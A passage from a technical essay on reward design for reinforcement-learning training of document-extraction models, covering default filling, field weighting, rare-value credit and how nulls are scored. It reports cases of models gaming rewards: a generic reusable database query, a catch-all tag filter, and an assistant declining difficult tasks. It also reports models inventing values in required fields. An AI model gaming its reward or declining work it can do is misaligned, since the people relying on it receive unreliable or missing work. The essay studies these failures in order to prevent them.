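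*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect such stages. A model trained by reinforcement learning generates its own training data, so what it learns next depends on what it already does. The paper derives the exact learning dynamics in a restricted setting and finds that this feedback can make a system learn one thing at a time, with long plateaus in between, even when learning several things in parallel would be better. The paper predates the use of GRPO on language models, but if the same happens in extraction, a flat score may mean that the model has finished learning the easy fields and still has more to learn from the documents.

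### When the default is the right answer

Default filling is arguably rational. A model that cannot tell whether a claim cites an exclusion should enter "absent", since this is right 70% of the time and there is no better option under the grader. The table for the toy model supports this view, because no use of the clue can beat the constant default when a is below 0.7.

The objection is correct about the individual answer, but it depends on the model's reading ability being fixed. If a file lacks the coverage letter and nothing else settles whether an exclusion applies, even a perfect reader can only go by the base rate, so the default is the best entry under a rule that counts only right answers. If the letter is in the file and cites clause 14, a competent reader would find it. A model that enters "absent" because it has not learned to search the file is guessing sensibly given what it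 can do, but training was supposed to teach it to search. At 95% reading accuracy the field would score 0.95 instead of 0.70. The output looks the same in both cases, and lock-in removes most of the reward for learning to read, so the model keeps entering the default even when the file contains the answer.

The clearest published case of a language model drifting to the majority answer under GRPO may be mostly of the first kind. Zhou, Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether a patient would be readmitted, using discharge summaries from MIMIC, a database of hospital records. About 22% of patients were readmitted. They first used supervised training, repeating the readmitted cases until both classes were equally common, and then ran GRPO on 8,000 summaries with eight samples each. Without class balancing during GRPO, the model predicted readmission for only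 6% of patients, and its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, fell from 0.620 before GRPO to 0.586. With balancing, it rose to 0.652.

A discharge summary often doesn't contain enough information to tell whether a patient will be readmitted. Before GRPO, the model's average accuracy over the two classes was about 62%, well below the 78% it would have scored by answering "no readmission" every time. In the toy model's terms, *a* was below the base rate, so the model could earn more reward by answering "no" more often. The result confirms that GRPO can push a model towards a majority answer, but it does not show that GRPO stops a model from learning to read something the document states.

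The same experiment on ContractNLI, where the answer is in the contract, produced no such collapse. Macro-F1 was 0.857 without class balancing and 0.851 with it, even though the rarest of the three classes made up only 11% of the data. Before GRPO, the model's average accuracy over the classes was already 83%, compared with 46% for always giving the most common answer on the test set. The toy model would predict this difference. A model can keep predicting a rare value if it already reads the field well when reinforcement learning begins, which is a reason to give it some supervised training on hard fields first.

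Skewed data has a milder effect when the skew is in the type of question rather than the answers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, used GRPO to train a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 4,000 prompts from four areas: mathematics, film reviews, factual questions and science questions. In the balanced version, each area supplied a quarter of the prompts. In each skewed version, one area supplied 75% and the others about 8% each. The skewed models did better on the tests for their main area and usually worse elsewhere. With mostly film reviews in training, accuracy on factual questions was 13.85%, compared with 14.90% for the balanced model. Average accuracy over the five tests fell from 46.74% to between 45.80% and 46.43%. Fewer prompts from an area give the model less practice but don't create a default answer, so these small losses are weak evidence of what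 happens in a field where one value is right 70% of the time.

### Generic answers that earn partial credit

In two training projects outside extraction, models settled on an output that suited the reward instead of the request. One of them, *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025), used GRPO to train models to turn questions into database queries, with partial credit for queries that returned partly correct results. One model, CodeGemma, began to reuse a long query that returned everything about an athlete's medals. Asked for the city where an athlete had won the most medals, it returned all the cities where she had won any. It could answer other questions by changing only the name in the query, and the partial credit kept reinforcing this. A second model, SQLCoder, did not start doing this under the same training, so not every model will take a shortcut that the reward allows.

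This resembles an extraction model that copies the date correctly and fills in the rest with defaults. The athlete's name is easy to copy from the question, and the rest of the query stays the same. The resemblance is only partial because the query returned the correct city among the others, whereas "absent" contains nothing from clause 14.

The second case comes from a commercial product, Sidekick, an assistant for people who run online shops. Shopify's *Building production-ready agentic systems* (2025) describes how it was trained to tasks that include turning requests into filters on a shop's customer data. When asked to select customers whose status is "enabled", the model learned to search for that word in the customer tags, a catch-all, instead of finding the field that holds the account status. Shopify also reports that the model sometimes explained why it couldn't help instead of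 attempting a difficult task. This is a form of the collapse into abstention that can occur when training rewards declining too much.

The reward combined syntax and schema checks with judgments from other language models, and Shopify had to update both to recognise the shortcuts. The accuracy of the syntax checks then rose from about 93% to 99%, and the correlation between the model judges and human judges rose from 0.66 to 0.75. After these changes, the quality of whole conversations matched that of the version trained on fixed examples. The case differs from default filling because the model took the word "enabled" in its tag filter from the request rather than guessing blindly, and because Shopify did not add up credit for separate fields. In both, however, a generic entry earned credit that only the right field should have earned.

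A search found no controlled experiment on default filling under per-field credit. Such an experiment would train the same model on similar documents with different base rates for the default, keep reading difficulty constant, and count the rare values the model gets right at each stage. It would also need a version with whole-record credit to separate the effect of per-field credit from that of GRPO itself.

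Some designers of closely related extraction systems anticipate the problem. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on receipts, with a reward averaged over 19 fields, many of them empty on a given receipt. Correctly leaving a field empty earns only 0.3, while a correct value earns up to 1. *ChestPheNoT* (2026), a system that extracts findings from radiology reports, gives credit for both valid JSON and correct findings. An empty list is valid JSON, so a model could have earned the format credit on every report without reading any of them. To prevent this, the designers gave a score of 0 to any output that has no findings when the reference record has at least one.

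## Choosing weights for fields and for rare values

A missed exclusion costs the insurer more than a wrong currency, so a grader can give the exclusion field a larger weight, withhold credit for the other fields when the exclusion is wrong, or give more credit for rare values than for common ones. The first two options widen the gap between a model that reads and one that guesses, but "absent" remains the best guess. Extra credit for rare values removes the advantage of guessing "absent", but it can lead a model to name clauses that don't apply, and a common step in GRPO can cancel the extra credit.

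### Weights between fields

Suppose the insurer gives currency and injury a weight of 0.1 each, the date 0.2 and the exclusion clause 0.6. The shortcut model then scores 0.801 and the reading model 0.872. The gap grows only from 0.053 to 0.071, because "absent" is right on 70% of claims and gives the shortcut model 0.42 of the 0.60 points for that field. The gaps in the four fields are 0.09, 0.02, 0 and 0.10. The overall gap is a weighted average of these, so no choice of weights can raise it above 0.10.

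A larger weight doesn't reduce the default's head start in training either. In the toy model, raising the exclusion field from a quarter of the score to 0.6 multiplies the growth of both b, the general preference for "absent", and s, the use of the clue, by 2.4, so the preference still grows faster whenever the clue is right less than 70% of the time. Extra weight can also worsen lock-in. In the previous section's calculation with a drift penalty of 0.04, a field worth 0.6 of the score settles at 99.8% "absent" instead of 92%, and only about 2% of groups of eight still contain another answer.

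Within a group of samples, a field's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much the samples differ on it. If 70% of the samples get the date right and 1% find the clause, the standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.10. With weights of 0.2 for the date and 0.6 for the clause, the products are 0.09 and 0.06, so the date has more influence despite having a third of the weight. Fields with equal weights can also differ in influence. Godoy averages all fields equally, and the main text tests no other weights, but the similarity score for dates depends on how close they are, so a wrong date can earn part of the point. This reduces the difference in score between a careful sample and a careless one.

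*Think Inside the JSON* (Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova, 2025), which trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters to fill in JSON schemas, also weights fields equally, but only in half of the reward. That half is the share of keys with exactly the right value, counting keys that appear in either the model's record or the correct one. The other half is the ratio of the two records' lengths, so a record of the right length earns 0.5 even if every value is wrong. Averaging in length this way would halve the gap between the insurer's two models to 0.026. The reward is also rounded to one decimal place. In a schema with 13 fields, one more correct value adds less than 0.04, which often leaves the rounded reward unchanged.

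Experiments on other tasks suggest that moderate changes in weights have modest effects. *GDPO* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another, easier to earn, for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. An insurer that halves the weight of the date might also see little change in how well the model finds clauses, although the two mathematics rewards compete more directly than two fields of a record.

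In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan medical case reports using a reward with six components. They compared four sets of weights, including equal weights and one set that gave 60% of the total to finding and using sources. The average over four quality measures ranged only from 70.65 to 71.68. It fell to 69.83 when they removed the component that checks whether the model's searches find the original article about the patient. Their table doesn't show variation between repeated runs, so the differences between the four sets may be noise. The results suggest that designers should make sure the score measures everything important before adjusting the weights.

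Weights can also change during training. In *RadReason*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to count six types of error in radiology reports. At regular intervals, they computed the F1 score for each type and gave the weakest types more weight, keeping every weight between 1 and 2. Agreement with radiologists, measured by a rank correlation, rose only from 0.690 to 0.698 overall. It rose from 0.461 to 0.533 for wrong locations and from 0.194 to 0.317 for omitted comparisons, but fell from 0.571 to 0.450 for wrong severity. An insurer that changes its weights should therefore check every field afterwards, because the overall score can rise even when one field gets much worse.

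### Adding, multiplying and gating

Multiplying the fields separates the insurer's two models more clearly than weighting them. The table assumes that errors in different fields are independent.

| Scoring rule | Shortcut model | Reading model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.883 | 0.935 | 0.053 |
| Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.801 | 0.872 | 0.071 |
| Cube of the equal average | 0.745 | 0.853 | 0.109 |
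| Equal average, but 0 if the clause is wrong | 0.670 | 0.788 | 0.118 |
| Product of all four fields (whole-record credit) | 0.587 | 0.753 | 0.166 |

If the errors are related, the gap under whole-record credit can range from 0.04 to 0.27, depending on whether they fall on the same claims.

The wider gap comes with rarer rewards. Suppose training starts with the accuracies from the fictitious run in the previous section: 0.85 for currency, 0.90 for injury, 0.70 for the date and 20% of the clauses found. On claims that cite a clause, about 11% of sampled records are then fully correct, and 60% of groups of eight contain at least one such record. Whole-record credit can work at these accuracies. If the model finds only 1% of the clauses, 4% of the groups contain a fully correct record. In the other groups, every sample scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the claim, not even how to read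 the date.

Large schemas have this problem even when the model is accurate. The largest schema in Contextual AI's benchmark has 369 fields. If the model gets each field right 99% of the time and errors are independent, only 2.5% of records are fully correct, and about 18% of groups of eight and 55% of groups of 32 contain at least one such record. At 95% accuracy, fully correct records practically never occur. Errors tend to cluster in difficult documents, which makes fully correct records more common overall, but the difficult documents may still produce none.

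GRPO partly compensates for rare rewards when it divides by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in very large groups, this division weights a small improvement on a document by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. An improvement at p = 1% counts about five times as much as one at 50%. But at p = 1%, most groups of eight contain no successes. Wang and colleagues point out that GRPO's clipping limits how far the model's probabilities move in an update, but doesn't limit the large advantage that a rare success receives.

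A gate on the critical field is a compromise. In OpenAI's formula language, the insurer could write:

exclusion * (1 + currency + injury + date) / 4

A record with the wrong clause scores 0, while one with the right clause earns credit for each other correct field. At the start of the fictitious run, 20% of samples on claims with a clause would earn some credit, compared with 11% under whole-record credit. Raising the average field score to a power is even less strict. With a cube, a record with three of four fields right scores 0.42 instead of 0.75, and any record with at least one correct field scores above 0.

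*GDPO* tested a gate in its mathematics experiment by giving the length reward only for correct answers. Under GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Under the paper's own method, which normalises each reward separately, the gate raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Only the paper's method with the gate beat the model's accuracy before training, which was 55.4%. The gate favoured the harder goal, accuracy, more effectively than modest changes in weights did, but performance on the easier goal, length, got worse.

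Neither products nor gates make "absent" a worse guess. If the other fields are independent of the clause, a product multiplies the expected credit for every clause answer by the same number, the chance that the other fields are right. In the toy model, b and s therefore both grow more slowly, and b stays ahead. To change which answer has the highest expected credit within a field, the credit has to depend on the value.

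### Paying more for rare values

The simplest such rule gives 1/p(v) points for a correct value v, where p(v) is its base rate. A correct "absent" scores 1/0.70, or 1.43 points, and a correct clause scores 1/0.015, or 66.7. A model that guesses v without reading the document is right with probability p(v), so it averages 1 point per guess whichever value it chooses. If the grader requires scores between 0 and 1, as OpenAI's does, the insurer can divide every score by 66.7. A correct clause then scores 1 and a correct "absent" about 0.02.

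In the toy model, this reduces the push towards the default, "absent", from 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to 0.7 × (1/0.7) − 0.3 × (1/0.3) = 0. Any clue that is right more than half the time then makes the model rely more on the document.

The drawback appears when the model is still unsure after reading the document. Its expected credit for a value is the probability of that value given the document, divided by the base rate. The highest-scoring answer is the value whose probability rose most relative to its base rate, which may not be the most probable one. Suppose a model reads a claim and assigns 90% to "absent", up from a base rate of 70%, and 5% to clause 14, up from 1.5%. The expected credit is 0.90/0.70 = 1.29 for "absent" and 0.05/0.015 = 3.33 for clause 14, so the model maximizes its expected credit by naming clause 14. On 1,000 such claims, it would be right 50 times, compared with 900 if it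 answered "absent". For "absent" to be the highest-scoring answer, it would have to be about 47 times as probable as each clause.

A gentler rule subtracts the base rate of the value the model gives, whether or not that value is right. A correct "absent" earns 0.30 and a wrong one −0.70, while a correct clause earns 0.985 and a wrong one −0.015. Every blind guess earns 0 on average, and the toy model's push towards "absent" is again 0. On the example claim, "absent" earns an average of 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and clause 14 earns 0.05 − 0.015 = 0.035, so the model does better by entering "absent". The rule still distorts some answers. If "absent" had a probability of 75% and clause 14 had 10%, they would earn 0.05 and 0.085 on average, so the model would do better by naming the clause even though "absent" is more than seven times as probable.

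Balancing the training data has a similar effect to weighting, because a value that appears twice as often in training counts twice as much. A model trained on balanced data learns which value would be most probable if real claims were balanced the same way. The table applies each method to the example claim.

| Method | "absent" | clause 14 | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for any correct value | 0.90 | 0.05 | absent |
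| 1/p(v) for a correct value | 1.29 | 3.33 | clause 14 |
| 1/√p(v) for a correct value | 1.08 | 0.41 | absent |
| Subtract the base rate of the value given | 0.20 | 0.035 | absent |
| Half of the training claims cite a clause | 0.79 | 0.10 | absent |
| All 21 values equally common in training | 0.16 | 0.42 | clause 14 |

Balancing claims with and without an exclusion is therefore much safer than balancing all twenty-one answers. Square-root weighting is also a compromise. "Absent" has the higher expected credit when it is at least about seven times as probable as each clause, but it remains the best blind guess, earning 0.84 on average compared with 0.12 for a clause. *From Recognition to Reasoning* uses a similar compromise, applying a fixed discount to the credit for correct blanks.

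Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, used softened weights in GRPO to train a model that writes chest X-ray reports. Part of the reward is an F1 score over 14 possible findings, each weighted by one over the square root of its frequency. The weight applies to false alarms as well as correct findings, so inventing a rare finding is penalized more than inventing a common one. A grader that applies a weight of 1/p(v) only to correct values lacks this extra penalty.

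On a subset of 142 X-rays, removing the frequency weights lowered macro-F1 from 0.444 to 0.400. Micro-F1, in which common findings count more, stayed at 0.505. We would expect this pattern if the weights help with rare findings. On the full test set, however, macro-F1 fell only from 0.408 to 0.400 and micro-F1 from 0.545 to 0.538, so the benefit is probably smaller than it appears on the subset.

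### How the update can cancel a weight

Paying 1/p(v) for a correct value may have no effect at all. A correct value is by definition the reference value, so the weight depends only on the document. All samples in a GRPO group come from the same document and have the same weight w. If the clause is the only field, the weight multiplies every sample's score x, the group's mean and its standard deviation, and therefore drops out of the advantage:

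(w·x − w·mean) / (w·standard deviation) = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose one of four samples contains the right clause. With a weight of 1, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.73 for the correct sample and −0.58 for each of the others. With a weight of 66.7, the advantages are the same, so the push towards "absent" returns in the toy model. If the update only subtracts the mean, as in Dr. GRPO, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the weight still affects the advantages.

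The cancellation goes further when a group contains only two different scores. After division, the advantages depend only on which score is higher and how many samples have it, so any rule that scores a correct answer above a wrong one gives the same update. On a yes/no field trained alone, even subtracting the base rate has no effect. Under whole-record credit, any weight on the document also cancels, because each record scores either the full amount or 0.

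*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different weight, dividing the reward for an answer by how often the model gives that answer within the group. The method is meant for tasks with several good answers. In an extraction field with one correct value and no partial credit, the scores again take only two values, so later dividing by the standard deviation would cancel this weight as well.

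Subtracting the base rate does affect fields with more than two answers. Suppose a claim cites clause 14, and the samples contain only "absent" and clause 9. Under plain scoring, every sample scores 0 and the model learns nothing. With the base rate subtracted, a wrong "absent" scores −0.70 and clause 9 scores −0.015, so the update pushes the model away from "absent". This keeps the model naming clauses, but it also rewards naming the wrong one.

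When a record has several fields, a weight on a rare value changes only how much that field contributes to the advantages. The table shows the four records sampled for the leaking-pipe claim again, with the credit for the correct clause multiplied by ten.

| Sample | Date | Clause | Advantage with normal weight | Advantage with tenfold weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | +1.41 | +1.73 |
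| B | right | wrong | 0 | −0.50 |
| C | right | wrong | 0 | −0.50 |
| D | wrong | wrong | −1.41 | −0.72 |

The tenfold weight raises sample A's advantage by only 22%, and no weight could raise it above 1.73. Without the division, the advantage would rise from 0.25 to 1.94. The weight mainly reduces the date's influence. The difference between samples B and D, which differ only in the date, shrinks from 1.41 to 0.22.

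Several papers describe this problem in other settings. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) trains reasoning models to write shorter answers and adapts the length penalty to each problem. It shows that dividing by the standard deviation distorts the intended penalty, weakening it most on problems of medium difficulty, where correctness varies most between samples. *Plan-R1* (2025), which plans routes for vehicles, warns that the same division can distort priorities the designer set through the size of each reward. Agarwal and colleagues describe an update that is even less sensitive to weights. They define a sample's advantage as the share of other samples with a lower score, so a weight matters only if it changes the order of the samples.

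### Normalising each field separately

Normalising each field's scores within the group before adding them can keep an easy field from outweighing a hard one. *GDPO* does this, then rescales the totals across the whole batch of documents. Suppose that in a group of eight, six samples get only the date right, one gets only the clause right, and one gets both wrong. Adding the raw scores gives the seven samples with one correct field the same advantage, +0.38. Normalising each field first favours the rarer success, giving +0.91 to the sample with the clause and +0.20 to each of the six with the date, before the batch rescaling.

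*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, proves that adding the rewards first always discards this kind of information. *Decomposer* (2026), which converts musical scores into programs, notes that rewards with a large spread can dominate the total even when the others have substantial weight.

*GDPO* compared the two approaches on calling software tools, where a model must fill in the right parameters much as it fills in fields. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy over five runs rose from 30.2% with ordinary GRPO to 32.8%, and correctly formatted output rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. For a model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 1.7 points and correctly formatted output by 0.6. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would preserve the insurer's value weights, but the smaller model trained that way had an accuracy of 29.3% and produced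 no correctly formatted output. Dropping the division may be less risky when scores are well spread, since *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found that the choice made little difference when rewards within groups varied a lot.

Even when each field is normalised separately, a weight on a rare value cancels if it depends only on the reference value, as it did with the single field above. *GDPO* instead normalises each reward's advantage first and then multiplies it by its weight. Separate normalisation also magnifies rare mistakes, such as a single invented exclusion in a group of eight. Since most claims cite no clause, a model that explores the field still receives more punishment than reward.

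Huang and colleagues also normalise each component separately, but their frequency weights still have an effect because a single component covers all 14 findings and the weights determine how much each finding counts within it. The insurer could similarly group several rare fields into one weighted score.

### Balancing the data or weighting the update

Balancing the training set avoids the cancellation because it changes how often claims appear in training without changing the scores. The insurer can do this without discarding any claims, by including each of the 3,000 claims with a clause 2.33 times on average to match the 7,000 without one. However, the model may start to memorise the repeated claims.

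A designer who controls the training code can instead multiply the advantage by a weight after the division. Park and colleagues use a weight of at least 1 that increases with a species' rarity and with the model's error rate on that species before GRPO. A rare species that the model already recognises therefore gets little extra weight. They compared this method with sampling all species equally often during GRPO.

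| Training on squirrels | Accuracy on the rarest species | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 42.1% | 59.3% |
| GRPO with balanced sampling | 52.4% | 62.0% |
| GRPO with weighted advantages | 48.4% | 62.7% |

On all four of their datasets, balanced sampling did better on the rarest classes and weighted advantages did better overall. Using balanced sampling in the earlier supervised stage and weighted advantages in GRPO gave the best results on squirrels, with 60.3% on the rarest species and 68.8% overall. For a record with several fields, this kind of weight would multiply the whole record's advantage, so a claim with a rare clause would also have more influence on how the model learns to read dates. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), which extracts what patients say about their care, also weights each whole example by its rarest label. It trains on preferences between outputs and applies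 the weight directly to the training loss, so the weight doesn't cancel.

Neither method helps if the model always enters "absent", because repeating or amplifying a group with identical scores still provides no training signal about the clause. Zhou and colleagues therefore balanced the informative groups in their document classification experiments. They drew extra documents from each class, discarded groups in which all samples scored the same, and filled each class's quota from the rest. Performance peaked three to five times faster than with balancing alone. If a class had too few informative groups, they filled the gap with random documents from that class, which cannot restore the missing signal.

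If a hosted service doesn't publish its update rule, a customer can't tell from the documentation whether a weight on rare values works. Only balancing the set works regardless of whether the service divides by the standard deviation, although OpenAI's advice to "balance the set or up-weight rare cases" presents the two as alternatives. Even a service that says it uses GRPO may or may not divide, because versions differ. The customer can test this by training twice on the exclusion field alone, once with a correct clause worth ten times as much, and comparing how many clauses each model finds. If the numbers are about the same, the service probably cancels the weight. The starting model must still name some clauses, because otherwise neither run would have anything to reward.

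## Telling an absent value from an uncertain one

The insurer can't tell from an empty `exclusion_clause` field whether the claim cites no exclusion, the model declined to guess, or the model entered the most common value without reading the file. Weighting rare clauses changes the reward for a correct answer, but the record still contains the same null in all three cases.

### Three meanings of a blank

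The risk of relying on a blank depends heavily on why the model left it. If a model leaves the field empty without looking for a clause, 30% of the claims it leaves blank will have one. Suppose another model reads the files and is right on 95% of claims with a clause and 95% of those without. In 1,000 claims, it correctly leaves the field empty on 665 of the 700 without a clause and misses the clause in at most 15 of the other 300, so at most 2.2% of its blanks are wrong. A person should check any claim where the model left the field empty because a page was illegible, but the insurer can't tell those claims from others with an empty field.

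A grader that credits null as correct when a claim cites no exclusion has the same problem. It gives 70% of the field's points to a model that always leaves the field empty. It also scores a null the same way whether the model uses it to mean that no exclusion is cited or that the value is uncertain. If 30% of the illegible claims cite a clause, the same share as among all claims, a model that returns null for every illegible claim earns the full point on 70% of them and nothing on the rest, although it couldn't read any of them.

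A missing field is just as ambiguous. *HUGO-CS* (2026) is a dataset on cold spray, a metal-coating process, that a language model extracted from articles. When the model left out a field, either the article did not report that attribute or the model missed it. A related field sometimes shows which is true. If the model recorded that an optional step did not take place, the pipeline treats the missing settings for that step as empty.

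### What ExtractBench pays for a null

Zhang and colleagues' ExtractBench has a scoring rule for every combination of correct and predicted entries. Applied to the exclusion clause, the rules for a field with a single value are:

| Reference record | Model's entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| clause 14 | clause 14 | correct in precision and recall |
| clause 14 | clause 9 | error in both |
| clause 14 | null, or no key | error in both |
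| null | null, or no key | correct in both |
| null | clause 14 | error in both |

Overlooking a clause, naming the wrong one and inventing one all lower the score by the same amount. Each of these errors counts against both precision and recall, so precision and recall are equal.

A benchmark that gives credit for null rewards systems that leave a field empty when the document does. Zhang and colleagues describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms, and the rule penalizes it. Blanks are also too rare in their forms for guessing null to score well. In the 169 documents that people checked field by field, 84% of the fields have a marked location on the page, so a record full of nulls would be right on at most 16% of the fields. Most exclusion fields in the insurer's claims are blank, so using the same rule in training would reward a model for answering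 null by default.

A grader that counts a missing key as null would also reward a model for leaving the key out. An empty JSON object passes a check that only tests whether the output parses, and it would score as well on this field as always writing null. A grader can have this rule by accident. The code in *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* looks up each field with a Python function that returns an empty value when the key is missing, so a missing key matches an empty reference value. Contextual AI's ExtractBench distinguishes a value, an explicit null and a missing key, and reports omissions separately from invented values. A customer can log these categories during training even if the grader combines them into one score.

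Removing the credit for null may not help. Zhang and colleagues score repeated records differently from single fields, and a correctly empty list adds nothing to precision or recall. Suppose the insurer turns the exclusion into a list of records and the model gets the other three fields right. On a claim with no exclusion clause, an empty list leaves three correct fields out of three, for a score of 1. On a claim with one, an empty list gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, for an F1 of 0.86. A model that always returns an empty list then averages 0.96 over all claims, compared with 0.925 for a model that always enters null in a single field.

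The nulls in the reference records can also be wrong. To label scanned forms, Zhang and colleagues had up to five systems vote on each field and counted a missing field as a vote for null. When most systems voted null but at least one found a value, the researchers sent the field for further review in case the majority had missed it. An insurer whose reference records come from an older extraction system should check its nulls in a similar way, or it may train the new model to repeat the old system's omissions.

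### Format credit for an empty output

The reward formula in *ChestPheNoT* shows how much difference its exception makes, the score of 0 for an empty output when the reference has findings:

reward = 0.7 × match + 0.15 × format

The match score averages precision and recall over pairs of a finding and its status, and a perfect output earns 0.85. Without the exception, an empty list would earn 0.15 on a report that contains findings, the same as a list in which every finding is wrong. An empty list would also be the safest way to earn the format points, because a longer output has more room for formatting errors. With the exception, any valid attempt on such a report earns more than an empty list.

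The exception leaves the credit for correct blanks in place. If 70% of reports had no findings, just as 70% of the insurer's claims have no exclusion, a model that always returned an empty list would still earn 70% of the maximum reward, compared with 75% without the exception. A model can also avoid the exception by listing a single finding. If a report has four findings and the model lists one of them correctly, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.25. It earns 0.59, which is 69% of the maximum. Using F1 instead of the plain average would reduce that share to 51%. These percentages are calculated from the formula and are not results from the paper.

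### When silence counts as absence

How unmentioned values are treated can also change how much a model seems to have learned. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, trained a vision-language model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from a chest X-ray. The model could mark each finding as present or absent, or leave it out. A second model, the checker, received the checklist and one sentence from a radiology report, such as "No pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lung), but not the X-ray. It decided whether the checklist supported the sentence. The checklist earned 1 point if this decision matched a label derived from the report, and 0 otherwise.

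During training, a program put the findings in a fixed order and marked any that the model left out as absent before the checker read the list. Leaving a finding out therefore earned about the same reward as marking it absent. The untrained model listed 10.4 of the 12 findings on average. After 40 steps of GRPO, three runs that differed only in their random seed averaged 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9.

The researchers tested the checklists on pairs of X-rays whose labels differ only in the finding the sentence describes. The score is the share of pairs with both verdicts right minus the share with both wrong, so a checklist that ignores the image scores 0. Two checkers read the same saved checklists, first as written and then in the training format, which fills in the absences. One was the checker used in training, and the other was MedGemma, a medical model not used in training. The table gives the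 improvement from training in percentage points.

| Patients | Checker | As written | Absences filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | training checker | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Validation set | independent checker | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Held-out test set | training checker | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| Held-out test set | independent checker | 12.5 | 9.6 |

On the validation set, the independent checker measured almost twice as much improvement as the training checker when the checklists were left as written, and about half as much once the absences were filled in. The effect of the format differed between the two checkers by 6.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5). The model learned something about the images. A simple program that always counts an unmentioned finding as absent measured gains of 8.3 points on the validation set and 12.6 on the test set.

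Checkers differ widely in how they treat findings that the checklist doesn't mention. Vosoughi and colleagues gave eight checkers correct negative statements about such findings. Gemma-3-4B accepted 1% of these, the training checker 64%, MedGemma 79% and Phi-4-mini 97%. Marking the unmentioned findings as absent raised acceptance to at least 97% for every checker except Gemma-3-4B. But it also led those seven checkers to accept 90% to 97.5% of the incorrect negative statements, which denied unmentioned findings that were labeled present.

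Adding a sentence to tell the checkers that any unlisted finding is absent did not solve the problem. The format's effect on the two main checkers still differed by 7.4 points. In another test, the researchers marked the missing findings as "not assessed", and the measured gains were 3.7 and 6.6 points, close to those for the checklists as written.

Making the model complete the checklist didn't help it tell the images apart either. In a follow-up, the researchers deducted up to 0.25 points in proportion to the number of findings the model left out. All three new runs then listed all 12 findings on every validation checklist, but no checker detected a further gain. One of these runs marked a finding as present on 46% of 149 images whose reports recorded it as absent, compared with 28% for the matching run without the deduction.

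Supervised training on the same task produced a clear case of default filling. The labels mark an average of only 1.63 of the 12 findings as present, so "absent" is right for 86% of entries. A model trained to reproduce the complete label checklists marked nothing as present on 432 of 476 validation checklists, although only 17.7% of images have no findings. It got no better at telling the images apart. When the researchers trained only on the present-or-absent marks and gave "present" 6.35 times the weight, that ability improved by 15.1 points. A checklist with every finding marked absent looks more careful than a blank one but can contain just as little information about the image.

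Software extracted the labels from the reports, and no radiologist checked them. The researchers planned the 6.2-point comparison in advance, but neither checker's own change on the validation set is clearly different from zero. They chose to compare formats on the test set only after seeing earlier results. The independent checker's results did not meet the study's limit on false alarms. A second vision-language model, trained once with the same method, showed no detectable gain and ended up listing one finding per checklist. There was no comparable difference between checkers in an experiment with everyday photographs, perhaps because the models already identified the object correctly about 95% of the time.

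The insurer's exact-match grader always scores null the same way, which avoids disagreements between graders about what null means. Such disagreements could arise if an insurer used a language model to judge records, especially if it trained with one judge and evaluated with another.

### Schemas that force an answer

If a schema requires a string in every field, null is not a valid entry. Some services enforce the schema while the model writes, by blocking any token that would break it. The model must then put text in the exclusion field even if the claim cites no exclusion. It can write "not stated" in a free-text field, but if the field accepts only dates or one of twenty listed clauses, the model has to make up an entry when the document gives no value.

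Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked 13 models how people had reacted to a social media post, but showed them only the number of likes and replies. When asked for prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials. When required to fill in JSON fields, it invented one in all 40, but it never did when each field also allowed null or "insufficient evidence". Ten of the 13 models invented reactions every time the fields were required. The nine models with downloadable weights still invented them in 60% to 100% of trials when they could decline, so adding that option is not always enough.

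The type of field also mattered. Usman gave GPT-5.5 twenty support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. It chose a customer mood from the fixed list every time, but never made up a quote, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. Usman constructed these cases and did not train the models further. Under the insurer's grader, training could discourage such disclaimers. If the reference value is null, exact matching gives "not stated" no more credit than an invented clause, unless the grader treats "not stated" as equivalent to null. In all 40 trials with the social media post, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required fields and wrote prose instead of JSON, which a parsing gate would score as 0.

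Prompts can also instruct a model to fill gaps. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests structured output from images, instructs models to enter "#" in a required text field they cannot extract, and the first listed option in a field with fixed choices, unless the schema supplies its own default. A reader can recognise "#" as a placeholder, but if the insurer's currency list starts with USD, a model that cannot extract the currency will enter USD, which looks like a real reading.

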